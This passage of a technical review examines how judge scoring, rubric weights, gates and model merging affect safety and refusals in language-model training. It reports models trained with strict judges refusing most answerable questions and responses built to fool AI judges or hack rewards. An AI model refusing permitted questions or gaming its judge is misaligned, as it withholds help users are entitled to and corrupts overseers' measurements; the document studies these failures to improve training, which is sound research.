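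A majority vote of five judges barely helped. It still rejected ten or eleven of the same twelve answers, and the two models trained with it refused to answer questions about 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. Models trained with the real answers refused at most 2%.

Taking the judges' lowest score instead of their average could spread such doubts further. At a more lenient threshold, Llama refused about 40% of questions about former capitals after training with either of two judges, and under 10% with either of two others. With the lowest score, a rejection by either of the first two would stand even if the other judges accepted the answer. Even a few rejections can cause many refusals. In another test, rejecting only four of the category's twelve answers, in a training set of 750 questions, led Llama to refuse 85% of the category.

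The usual totals don't show the loss. Models trained with strict judges and models trained with equally frequent random rejections refused about the same number of questions they could have answered, but the refusals of models trained with strict judges fell on particular kinds of question. Yue and Vance recommend checking the judge before training by collecting the answers that the untrained model gives consistently, having the judge score them, and counting the rejections for each kind of question. If the judge rejects most of one kind, the trained model will probably stop answering it.

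## Can good marks on minor criteria offset a safety failure?

The members of a reward ensemble all score the same quality, so when they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. Developers also combine scores for different qualities, such as safety, accuracy and tone. A polite reply can still be dangerous, so these scores can differ without any of them being wrong, and averaging them can hide a real failure.

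A common way to combine qualities is a rubric reward. An AI judge checks a response against each criterion on a list, and a formula turns the verdicts into one number:

$$R = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$, and $s_i$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a rubric for advice about a child's fever has one safety criterion, a correct dose, with a weight of 3. Nine other criteria, such as a kind tone and a clear layout, have a weight of 1 each. A reply with the wrong dose that meets all nine others scores 9/12, or 0.75. A reply with the right dose that meets only five of them scores 8/12, or 0.67, so training favours the reply with the wrong dose.

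A safety weight above 4 would reverse the order of these two replies. The weight must exceed 9, the sum of the other weights, to guarantee that no reply with the wrong dose beats one with the right dose.

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give a simpler example with equal weights. A reply that names the wrong capital of France beats a correct one because it has a heading and a friendly closing. To fix this, they have a language model compare the criteria two at a time, and they calculate weights from its answers. These weights ranked replies more accurately than equal weights did. But each comparison records only which criterion matters more, and the method converts every verdict into the same fixed ratio. If the correct dose were judged more important than each of nine equally minor criteria, that ratio would have to exceed 9 to prevent good marks on all nine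 from offsetting a wrong dose.

Rubrics written by experts also let good marks on minor criteria offset much of a failure on an essential one. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) examined 60 of these rubrics, half for professional tasks and half for command-line tasks. One language model, simulating five experts, identified the essential criteria. In the worst case, where a response failed only the essential criterion with the lowest weight, it kept 95% of the score on average. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where the researchers could compare the criteria's weights with how essential they were, criteria with higher weights tended to be less essential.

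### Equal weights, unequal influence

Even a well-chosen weight may not have the intended effect. Many judges give a continuous score for each criterion instead of a pass or fail, based on how much more probable the judge finds "yes" than "no". Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, define a criterion's gain as the difference between the judge's average score for responses that meet it and for those that don't:

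$$\Delta_k = \mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid \text{met}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid \text{not met}]$$

A criterion's influence is its weight multiplied by its gain. If the judge is less confident about doses (a gain of 10) than about tone (a gain of 30), a dose criterion with a weight of 3 counts only as much as a tone criterion with a weight of 1. Differences of this kind are common: with one small judge, Mistral-7B, gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9.

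Rescaling the scores so that every criterion had the same gain made the rankings worse when Fan and colleagues tried it using the true labels. The share of response groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% on one dataset and from 14.9% to 12.4% on another. A small gain often means that the judge can barely tell success from failure on that criterion, so dividing by it magnifies the judge's errors. Capping very high and very low scores instead raised the two shares to 77.2% and 16.1%.

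Capping stops one confident score from dominating the total, but it doesn't stop good marks on minor criteria from offsetting a safety failure. In these tests, the correct ranking was defined by how many criteria each response met. By that standard, a response that meets nine criteria but gives the wrong dose should rank above one that meets six and gives the right dose.

### The same criteria, combined differently

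*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether adding up scores on separate criteria itself does damage. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical questions, with an AI judge checking each answer against a rubric. A different AI judge then graded the model on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is its score on detailed checklists like those used in training. Appropriateness is its score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

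| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by about 5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in text.

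The researchers could see the incentive before any training, when they edited the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Mentioning a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. An answer that dropped the crucial advice and added one medical term could therefore score higher than the original.

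Sorting the same criteria into a few groups, and counting a group only if the answer met every criterion in it, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The wording of the criteria didn't change, so part of the loss must have come from how the reward combined them. ProRubric, the researchers' own method, also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that stops the group from counting.

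This is better evidence against adding up separate marks than for strict gates. A judge that read the whole list and gave one overall score did as well as ProRubric, and so did a version of ProRubric that gave partial credit for each group. In all three, no single criterion earns points by itself.

All the versions trained by reinforcement learning also remained far below the untrained model on appropriateness. ProRubric still adds up its groups' scores, so extra material can raise the score, and its answers were three times as long as the untrained model's. The effect also depends on the task. With a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 29 points in medicine, 11 in science and 7 in general dialogue, but rose by 16 in writing.

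### Letting one failure override the total

Developers tried to prevent this kind of compensation well before rubrics became popular. For Llama 2 (2023), an open chat model, Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and combined them with a rule:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_{\text{safety}} & \text{if the prompt is risky or } R_{\text{safety}} < 0.15 \\ R_{\text{helpfulness}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

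When a reply's safety score is below 0.15, that score becomes its reward, however helpful the reply is. Above that threshold, the reward on ordinary prompts is the helpfulness score alone. An unsafe reply can therefore get a higher reward than a safe one. For example, a reply with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while a safe reply with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets only 0.05.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), from OpenAI, describes a smoother rule that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1. A completely unsafe reply gets zero, however helpful it is, but helpfulness can offset a partial safety failure. A reply with 0.5 for safety and 1 for helpfulness gets 0.5 overall, which is higher than the 0.4 given to a perfectly safe reply with 0.4 for helpfulness.

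A gate is stricter because it sets the whole reward to zero if the response fails a designated criterion. *HealthCraft* (2026), a training environment for emergency medicine, has a gate for every safety-critical criterion, and models often meet 10 of a task's 11 criteria and still score zero. *CARE* (2026) uses gates against reward hacking. It multiplies the weighted sum by pass-or-fail checks for particular ways of cheating.

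In the fever example, a gate on the dose gives the following scores, with a very large safety weight for comparison:

| Reply | Sum, safety weight 3 | Sum, safety weight 10 | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose, all nine others | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Right dose, five others | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Wrong dose, two others | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0 |

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model with a gate on questions about images. Each rubric divides its criteria into essential and additional ones. The reward is zero if the response gets less than half marks on any essential criterion, or only partial marks on two or more. The researchers compared this with training that checks the task outcome as a whole, on three sets of training questions. The model averaged 73.5 on 15 benchmarks before training:

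| Training questions | Outcome only | Rubric with gate |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The gains are consistent but small, and none of the tasks concerned safety. The gate is also not the only difference between the two methods, since the rubrics reward intermediate steps and the scoring method is new. Without a version that keeps the rubrics and removes the gate, it is unclear how much the gate contributed.

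*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) studies safety in agents that use tools such as email or file systems. Its rubrics cover four dimensions: which tools the agent uses, what inputs it gives them, whether its final response is safe, and how helpful it is. Some criteria are non-negotiable, but breaking one penalizes only its own dimension, and the reward is still a weighted sum of all four.

That means high scores on some dimensions can offset a failure on another. On legitimate but sensitive requests, the weights are 2.5 for tool use, 2 for inputs, 1.5 for the response and 2.5 for helpfulness, and each dimension normally scores between −1 and 1. Suppose a failed dimension scores −1. An agent that passes private data to a tool but does everything else perfectly scores 4.5/8.5, or 0.53. An agent that is perfectly safe but completely unhelpful scores 3.5/8.5, or 0.41, so training would reward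 the leak more. On harmful requests, which made up 2,000 of the 2,353 training cases, helpfulness has a weight of zero and can't offset anything.

The method still made agents much safer. Qwen3-8B's average risk score on four safety benchmarks fell from 52.7% to 15.9%, compared with 24.2% for the best alternative. With the larger Qwen3-14B, the advantage over the same alternative was only 1.6 points. Qwen3-8B's score on ordinary tool use fell from 83.7% to 79.5%.

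That alternative gave a reward only if the agent passed every one of a few simple checks, which makes it close to a pure gate. Training a third model, GLM-4.7-Flash, with it left the model unable to make usable tool calls, and two further attempts failed in the same way. The sum of four dimensions kept working. A pass-or-fail verdict from a separate safety model caused the same collapse, so the problem is probably that the reward had too few levels. Loye and colleagues removed each dimension in turn to measure its effect but didn't test the non-negotiable rule separately.

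### When every response fails

Coarse rewards cause trouble because of how training learns from them. The rubric experiments above mostly use an algorithm called GRPO, which samples several responses to a prompt, often eight, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight fail the gate, they all score zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. When a model passes the gate with probability $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^8$:

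| Chance that one response passes | Chance that all eight fail |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 5% | 66% |

The model therefore learns least from the prompts on which it is most often unsafe. Ties also arise when every response passes. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a version of ProRubric that put all the criteria into one all-or-nothing group gave every response the same reward in about two thirds of response groups. It scored 1.5 points lower on coverage than a version with several smaller groups of criteria, but the same on appropriateness.

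A very large safety weight avoids these ties, but the resulting training signal may be worse than none. If all eight replies give the wrong dose, their scores differ only on minor criteria, so training reinforces the wrong dose given with the kindest tone and the clearest layout. Llama 2's rule handles this case better because it ranks unsafe replies by their safety scores alone, which puts a slightly excessive dose above a lethal one. This requires a safety score with several levels and a judge that is reliable at the bottom of the scale.

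A gate stops good marks from offsetting a failure within one response, but training raises the average reward over many responses, so good responses can still offset failures in others. Suppose a cautious style of answering always gives the right dose and meets five of the other criteria, scoring 0.67. A bolder style meets all ten criteria four times out of five but gives the wrong dose the fifth time. It averages 0.80 under the gate, so training favours it, as it would at any failure rate below one in three. If a failure scored −1 instead of 0, the bolder style would average only 0.60, and training would favour the cautious one. The break-even point would then be one failure in six. Developers who want fewer failures than that need a larger penalty, which would also apply to responses that are wrongly rejected.

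### Gates that misfire

If five independent gates each wrongly reject 5% of good responses, together they reject 23% of them. The same happens when an ensemble of five reward models uses its lowest score. A mistaken verdict in a weighted sum lowers a response's score by at most that criterion's share, whereas a mistake at any one gate rejects the response outright.

Yu and colleagues' judge scored 95.0% of individual criteria correctly, but errors add up across the roughly three criteria per response, so it scored all of them correctly on only 87.3% of responses. Random mistakes mainly slow training. A judge that consistently rejects one kind of good answer does more harm, as Yue and Vance found when strict judges trained models to stop naming the capitals of former states.

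Gates can also let bad responses through, and reinforcement learning will push a model toward the ones that pass. Yu and colleagues tested their judge on faulty responses they had written. It gave undeserved credit on 5.6% of criteria when an answer was wrong but plausible, 11.5% when the response never gave a final answer, and 18.0% when the response was designed to fool it. Where possible, the judge only extracts a value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. Without that program, the rates rose to 15.1% for responses with no final answer and 21.2% for those designed to fool the judge.

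This is a reason to base gates on facts that a program can check. Many of *HealthCraft*'s safety criteria depend on whether the model placed a particular medical order, which the simulated hospital logs. A program also checks nearly all the criteria in RUBAS, such as which tools the agent called. The exception is whether a response counts as a refusal.

### Giving less weight to scattered ratings

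No program can reliably decide whether a reply stereotypes a group or respects someone's privacy. For rules like these, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, propose setting the weights by how widely an AI judge's ratings are spread. They had Llama3-70B rate the replies in about 70,000 pairs on ten safety rules, and calculated the entropy of each rule's ratings:

$$H_k = -\sum_{z} p_k(z)\ln p_k(z), \qquad w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

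Here $p_k(z)$ is the share of replies that got rating $z$ on rule $k$. Entropy is zero if every reply gets the same rating and highest if the ratings are spread evenly over the scale. The setting $\tau$, normally 2, controls how strongly the method penalises spread.

The rules with the most scattered ratings were also the worst at predicting which reply people had preferred. The correlation between the ratings' entropy and their accuracy was −0.93, though across only ten rules. On the safety part of RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the better reply was chosen 88.5% of the time with ENCORE's weights and 85.5% with equal weights. Most of the gain came from one of the five tasks, where accuracy rose from 79.4% to 91.9%. With a second base model, overall accuracy also rose, from 77.7% to 83.1%.

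ENCORE's weights are still fairly even. On a five-point scale with the normal setting of $\tau$, no rule can have more than $\sqrt{5}$, or about 2.2, times the weight of another. With ten rules, none can have more than 20% of the total weight, so a reply that completely fails one safety rule can still get at least 80% of the maximum score if it gets full marks on the rest. Lowering $\tau$ to 0.2 would allow one rule to have 3,125 times the weight of another, which could leave the second rule with almost no effect on the score.

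Whether a lower weight removes noise depends on where the spread comes from. Entropy splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\text{rating}) = H(\text{rating} \mid \text{reply}) + I(\text{rating};\text{reply})$$

The first part is noise, the spread that would remain if the judge rated the same reply repeatedly. A rule with a lot of noise deserves less weight. ENCORE also penalises the second part, even though it measures how much the ratings depend on the reply, which is what a rule is meant to capture.

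Suppose the judge correctly gives half the replies in a dataset a 1 for dangerous doses and the other half a 5 for correct ones. These ratings have an entropy of 0.69. On another rule, 95% of replies get a 5 and the rest get a 1, which gives an entropy of 0.20. ENCORE gives the dose rule 22% less weight than the other rule, despite its accurate ratings, because dangerous doses are common in the data. A rule on which every reply gets the same rating would get the most weight, although it can't affect any ranking.

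Li and colleagues support their method with a theorem that training would give a "maximally entropic" rule almost no weight. But the theorem assumes that such a rule rates good replies no higher than bad ones. This makes the rule uninformative by definition, whereas a rule with scattered ratings can still be informative.

The risk is greatest for a contested rule. Li and colleagues measured a rule's accuracy by how often its ratings favored the reply people had preferred, so a rule that protects something most raters overlook would look inaccurate even if the judge applied it perfectly. If people also disagree about what the rule forbids, an AI judge that learned from their writing may give widely varying ratings. ENCORE would then reduce the rule's weight because of a dispute about values, just as it would if the judge were careless.

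Rating each reply in a sample several times would separate the two parts of the entropy. If the judge often gives the same reply different ratings, the developer can clarify the rule or lower its weight. If the judge rates each reply consistently, the spread of ratings across replies is no reason to lower the weight. Consistent ratings can still reflect only one side of a dispute, so for a contested rule the developer also needs ratings from the people the rule is meant to protect.

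## Does merging weights dilute safety training?

A strict reward can teach a model never to recommend a dangerous dose. This training changes the model's weights, which developers sometimes average with the weights of models that learned something else. If only one of the models learned to refuse dangerous requests, the averaged model may refuse fewer of them than that model did.

### Soups and task vectors

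In 2022, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of one model with different training settings and averaged the copies' weights, which improved accuracy and robustness. They called the averaged model a model soup.

In 2023, Ilharco and colleagues described merging in terms of task vectors, which also covers models trained for different tasks. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after and before a round of fine-tuning. A merged model adds a share of each task vector to the common starting point:

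$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_{t}\lambda_t\tau_t, \qquad \tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $\theta_t$ is the model fine-tuned on task $t$, and $\lambda_t$ is the share of the change from $\theta_0$ to $\theta_t$ that the developer keeps. If there are $n$ models and every $\lambda_t$ is $1/n$, the result is the plain mean of their weights.

The common starting point matters because a network's internal units have no fixed order. Swapping two units, along with their connections, leaves the output unchanged. Two networks trained separately may do the same job with their units in a different order, and averaging them would blend unrelated units. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* explains that fine-tuning mostly keeps each unit in the role it acquired in pretraining, so units in models with a common starting point still match.

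The survey also gives a limit on the damage. If $\ell$ is the training loss and $\kappa$ bounds how sharply it curves, then

$$\ell\left(\frac{\theta_1+\theta_2}{2}\right) - \frac{\ell(\theta_1)+\ell(\theta_2)}{2} \le \frac{\kappa}{8}\,\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$$

Merging models whose weights are twice as far apart can increase the loss by up to four times as much. But the loss is an average over many texts, so a merged model could stop refusing a few kinds of dangerous request without changing the loss much.

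### Divided or overwritten

Suppose a developer averages three models that all began from the same untrained-for-safety model $\theta_0$, and only one of them had safety training:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \tfrac{1}{3}\tau_{\text{safety}} + \tfrac{1}{3}\tau_{\text{maths}} + \tfrac{1}{3}\tau_{\text{code}}$$

The average keeps a third of the weight change that safety training made.

Now suppose that all three began from a chat model that already had safety training, and then specialised in maths, code and medicine:

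$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{chat}} + \tfrac{1}{3}\tau_{\text{maths}} + \tfrac{1}{3}\tau_{\text{code}} + \tfrac{1}{3}\tau_{\text{medicine}}$$

Safety training is part of $\theta_{\text{chat}}$, so merging does not scale it down. But the specialists' changes may have overwritten it, which can happen even when their training data is harmless. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four chat models on school mathematics and then gave them harmful prompts. The share of harmful replies rose in all four, including from 5.0% to 27.8% in Llama 2.

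Averaging can repair some of this damage. If each of the three specialists overwrote safety training in a different way, the merged model has only a third of each specialist's damage, but if all three changed the same weights in the same direction, averaging doesn't reduce the damage, just as it doesn't reduce an error shared by every model in a reward ensemble.

Many real merges combine the two cases. A developer may merge a chat model with a specialist trained from the raw pretrained model. The difference between their weights then includes the safety training that the specialist lacks, so moving the merged model towards the specialist also moves it away from safety.

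### How much behaviour survives

A merge that keeps a third of the weight change from safety training can preserve some refusals completely and lose others. Suppose a model refuses whenever an internal danger signal exceeds 1.5, and full safety training raises the signal from 0 to 6 for blatant requests and from 0 to 2 for disguised ones. If the signal shrinks in proportion to the weight change, the merged model's signal is 2 for blatant requests and 0.67 for disguised ones, so it would still refuse every blatant request but none of the disguised ones.

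Safety training is also spread unevenly over a network, and its parts depend on each other. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied selected weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. They tested the hybrids on harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. In one pair, based on Llama 3.1, copying only the first half of the layers restored 2 of 30 refusals on one benchmark, and copying only the second half also restored 2, so most of the refusals needed weights from both halves. In five of six searches for the best combination, adding more safety-trained weights at some point reduced the number of refusals.

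Two experiments show how much the effect of merging depends on the behaviour tested. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B, a small chat model, to refuse jailbreak prompts and another to grade the harmfulness of medical prompts from 0 to 3, then averaged the two copies' weights. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) blended chat models with the pretrained models they came from. The table includes their Gemma-3-12B results on following instructions and on ToxiGen, a test about toxic language. The last column is calculated from their scores.

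| Behaviour | Weight change kept | Score before training | Score after full training | Score after merging | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing jailbreaks | 50% | 28.7 | 88.0 | 81.1 | 88% |
| Grading harm | 50% | 0.3 | 77.0 | 12.7 | 16% |
| Following instructions | 90% | 19.4 | 77.1 | 76.2 | 98% |
| Following instructions | 50% | 19.4 | 77.1 | 47.5 | 49% |
| ToxiGen | 90% | 43.2 | 86.4 | 58.2 | 35% |
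| ToxiGen | 50% | 43.2 | 86.4 | 43.3 | 0% |

Moving the chat model's weights a tenth of the way back to the pretrained model hardly affected instruction-following but removed about two thirds of the improvement on ToxiGen. With a second chat model, Qwen-2.5-7B, the same step removed the entire improvement. A developer who tested only instruction-following after merging would have missed the loss.

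ToxiGen may measure whether a model recognises toxic text, although Hu and colleagues present it as a test of how toxic a model's writing is. The Gemma score is exactly 43.2 for the pretrained model and for the first three blends. Four different models would be unlikely to get identical scores if the test scored their writing, but they would get identical scores on a classification test if they all gave the same answer to every question. Recognition was also what merging damaged most in the experiment by Choudhary and colleagues.

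If the four levels in that experiment were equally common, random grades would have been right about a quarter of the time. The merged model was right 12.7% of the time, so it probably often refused instead of giving a grade. It still refused in response to danger, but had lost the finer judgment needed to grade it.

### Merging chat models with less safe specialists

The best-known warning comes from Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch*. They merged the chat models Mistral and Llama 3 with models specialized in science (MAmmoTH), mathematics (WizardMath) and biology (OpenBioLLM). They then gave the merged models 1,733 unsafe prompts and used a separate safety model to judge the replies.

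Hammoud and colleagues tried three ways of combining the task vectors and several ways of choosing the shares $\lambda_t$. The table shows the percentage of safe replies with one combining method, TIES. For "Broad search", they tried many settings and kept the one with the best specialist accuracy. The other two columns show results from an automatic search that scored each merged model on generated questions, either about the specialism alone or about both the specialism and safety.

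| Models merged | Each model alone | Broad search | Automatic, specialism only | Automatic, specialism and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, MAmmoTH | 91.5, 64.8 | 72.7 | 61.6 | 78.1 |
| Llama 3, OpenBioLLM | 97.9, 48.3 | 89.3 | 79.8 | 96.0 |
| Mistral, WizardMath, MAmmoTH | 91.6, 80.0, 65.0 | 76.5 | 49.1 | 76.6 |

The subtitle fits some of these merges better than others. Merging Llama 3 with OpenBioLLM gave 89.3% safe replies after the broad search, much closer to the safe model than to the unsafe one. But two of the merges chosen only for their specialist answers were less safe than any of the models they combined. Unlike averaging scores, averaging the weights of several models can produce a result worse than all of them.

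To remedy this, the researchers treated safety as one more skill. An uncensored model wrote dangerous questions, the models being merged answered them, and the researchers kept the refusals as examples. They then searched for shares of each model that would reproduce both these refusals and the specialists' answers. Specialist accuracy improved or stayed within half a point of the broad search's. With the same examples, a simpler way of choosing the shares improved safety by only 1.5 to 3 points.

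Some of the benefit of adding safety examples may have come from making up for poor generated questions. When the researchers replaced the generated biology questions with real ones, the search without safety examples produced 89.7% safe replies instead of 79.8%. Adding safety examples still raised the share of safe replies to 96.2%. The method needs at least one safe model in the merge, since it can only choose how much of each model to use.

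### One safety specialist among five

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, come closer to the simple case in which averaging divides safety training. They trained five specialists from the same model, for maths, code, following instructions, other languages and safety, and merged all five. With their largest model, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5, plain averaging never produced a model that refused more than 25.5% of harmful requests, while TIES reached 68.5%. Both methods started from the same kinds of specialist, so much of the refusal behaviour that plain averaging lost could have been kept.

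TIES may average a weight's changes over only some of the models. It first discards the smaller changes in each task vector. For each weight, it then checks whether the remaining changes add up to an increase or a decrease, and averages only the changes in that direction. Suppose the safety specialist raised a weight by 0.10 and the other four models changed it by 0.01, −0.01, −0.02 and 0. The plain mean is 0.016, but if TIES discards the four small changes, the merged model gets the full 0.10.

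A large change found in only one model can therefore survive, much as one reward model's low score does when an ensemble uses its lowest score, but a small change may be lost. In the experiment by Choudhary and colleagues, refusal training had changed the weights four to five times as much as harm-grading training. Where the two changes had opposite signs, TIES kept the refusal model's sign on 73.5% of the weights, and accuracy at grading harm fell to 0.6%, even lower than with plain averaging.

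The refusal model had also trained on about 29 times as many examples. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with equal amounts of data, which made the refusal changes smaller. Plain averaging still left harm-grading accuracy at only 10.5%, so the difference in size can't be the whole explanation. The two task vectors were almost at right angles, which shows that merging can lose a skill even when the vectors don't conflict overall.

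The choice of models to merge can matter as much as the merging method. A greedy soup adds models one at a time and keeps each one only if it improves the merged model's score on a validation test. Kozodoi and colleagues note that if the test measures only accuracy, a greedy soup may leave out the safety specialist. Their greedy soups refused at most 23% of harmful requests.

A developer also can't always make up for dilution by using larger shares. Hu and colleagues scaled up the whole weight change from a pretrained model to its chat version. The model scored 75.4% on following instructions at 1.1 times the change, but only 10.3% at twice the change.

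### Results where merging helped

Merging can also reduce the side effects of alignment training. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that a small language model became worse at translation and reading comprehension as its reward rose. The paper compared several remedies, including stopping training early, penalising large weight changes and averaging the weights from before and after RLHF. For a given reward, averaging preserved more of the earlier abilities than nearly any other method.

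Averaging still weakened alignment, lowering the reward as the other remedies did. The researchers also measured alignment mainly by a reward model's score, which could hide a small number of serious failures. The losses varied by layer, though, and averaging only the lowest layers improved both the reward and the other abilities. The researchers therefore developed a version that averages each part of the network in a different proportion.

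Hu and colleagues found that merging also brought models' confidence closer to their accuracy. Chat training had raised the models' average confidence on a difficult science test from about 40% to over 90% without a matching rise in accuracy. On a broad knowledge test, an equal blend of Gemma-3-27B's pretrained and chat versions cut the gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.48 to 0.22. The blend also answered 51.9% of questions correctly, more than either version.

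Scores on hazardous knowledge stayed nearly flat across all the blends, between 56% and 59% for Gemma. This is weak evidence of safety, because the chat version scored about the same as the pretrained one. The test measures a model's knowledge, not whether the model would share it with someone who asked. Hu and colleagues argue that no blend is less safe than the pretrained model, which anyone can download. But Qwen's blends did slightly worse than its pretrained version on both tests, and people who use a merged chatbot may expect it to be as safe as the chat model.

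In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained five versions of each of two chat models on preference data about helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness or combinations of these, then merged each set of five. Higher scores are better in every row, and the second test measures how often a model accepts harmless requests that look suspicious.

| Test | Llama 3 before | Llama 3, plain average | Mistral before | Mistral, plain average |
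|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 91.2 | 91.7 | 78.1 | 81.5 |
| Accepting harmless requests | 27.0 | 41.5 | 74.7 | 72.9 |
| Honesty | 53.5 | 57.8 | 62.2 | 60.6 |

Plain averaging didn't reduce safety in either model, as expected, since it doesn't divide the original safety training and some of the merged versions add to it. But Mistral's honesty score fell below its starting level after merging, even though the version trained on honesty data alone scored 65.2.

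Yang and colleagues conclude that merging models can work better than training one model on the combined data. That holds for their more elaborate merging methods, but on Llama 3, plain averaging did worse overall than two of their three ways of mixing the data. The overall score can also hide a loss of safety. One merging method raised Llama 3's acceptance of harmless requests to 70.0 but lowered its safety score from 91.2 to 88.0. The researchers counted this as a 34% improvement in harmlessness because they averaged the two raw scores before comparing the result with the original model's.

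### Merging that protects safety training

Safety-aware methods try to find the weights that matter for safety and treat them differently. SafeMERGE repairs a single chat model that later fine-tuning made less safe. For each layer, it subtracts the pretrained model's weights from the original chat model's and treats the result as the direction of safety training. If the later fine-tuning changed a layer in a direction that poorly matches the safety direction, SafeMERGE merges that layer with the corresponding layer of a model trained on safe replies. It leaves the other layers unchanged.

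Training Llama 3.1 on mathematics raised its rate of harmful replies from 11.3% to 28.3%. SafeMERGE lowered the rate to 8.8% without making the model worse at mathematics. When Djuhera and colleagues instead chose which layers to merge by how far their weights had moved, the rate fell only to 17.4%, and mathematics accuracy dropped from 78% to 42%. A large change to a layer is evidently a poor sign that it has become unsafe.

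Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LED-Merging*, combine specialists while trying to keep their important weights apart. They estimate how much each weight matters for a task from sample questions and answers, and keep the changes to weights that matter both before and after fine-tuning. If two tasks need to change the same weight, the method applies neither change. The table gives results for Llama 3 merged with a maths specialist and a code specialist:

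| Model | Harmful replies | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 chat | 21.5% | 81.1% |
| Maths specialist | 42.0% | 79.0% |
| Adding scaled task vectors | 32.0% | 13.1% |
| TIES | 41.3% | 53.0% |
| LED-Merging | 20.8% | 52.4% |

The code specialist alone gave harmful replies 61.3% of the time, so LED-Merging protected safety well. Ma and colleagues say that the method preserves 95% of the specialists' performance, but the merged model lost about a third of its mathematics accuracy. With Mistral, merging cut the chat model's harmful replies from 54.8% to 16.0% but did not pass on the mathematical skill that was the reason for merging. The merged model's mathematics accuracy was 50.3%, compared with 50.2% for the chat model and 75.4% for the specialist.

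A model that gives fewer harmful replies can also refuse too many harmless requests. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching*, addressed both problems by building one weight change that reduces harmful replies and another that reduces needless refusals. They then gave priority to weights that were important to the safety change but not to the other. In Llama 2, the success rate of jailbreak attacks fell from 24% to about 7%, and refusals of harmless requests on one test fell from 8% to 3%.

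These methods protect the behaviours their developers measure. LED-Merging uses sample questions to find important weights, so it may not protect a behaviour missing from the sample. If none of the questions concern disability, the merged model could lose what it learned from blind raters about how to hold a cane, and a benchmark of bomb-making requests wouldn't reveal the loss.

### Honesty and developers' practice

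Researchers have tested how merging affects refusal much more than how it affects honesty. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) examined one part of honesty, whether a model's explanation reflects how it reached its answer. It merged versions of the small model Gemma3-4B that had been trained for different aspects of this. The best merge scored 0.190 on a test that cuts the explanation short, compared with 0.097 for the original model and at most 0.116 for the two versions it combined. It also did better on two other tests, but slightly worse than the original on a test that rewords the explanation. So merging can strengthen one part of honesty and weaken another, as it did with refusing and grading harm.

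The risk depends on which models a developer merges. Cohere's *Command A* recommends merging runs that differ only in their random seeds, which is among the safer kinds of merging. If every run includes the same safety training, averaging doesn't shrink the change they share, though it can weaken features that only a few runs learned.

Combining specialists is riskier, but companies have commercial reasons to do it. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that companies often fine-tune models with fewer than 8 billion parameters, and that one merged model usually costs less to run than several specialists. Free software makes merging easy, and merged models have topped public leaderboards. Unless a leaderboard also tests safety, choosing a merge by its score alone repeats the search that gave Hammoud and colleagues their least safe models. At the largest scale, several developers now combine their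 specialists by distillation instead.

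## Does training on consensus lose correct answers that few give?

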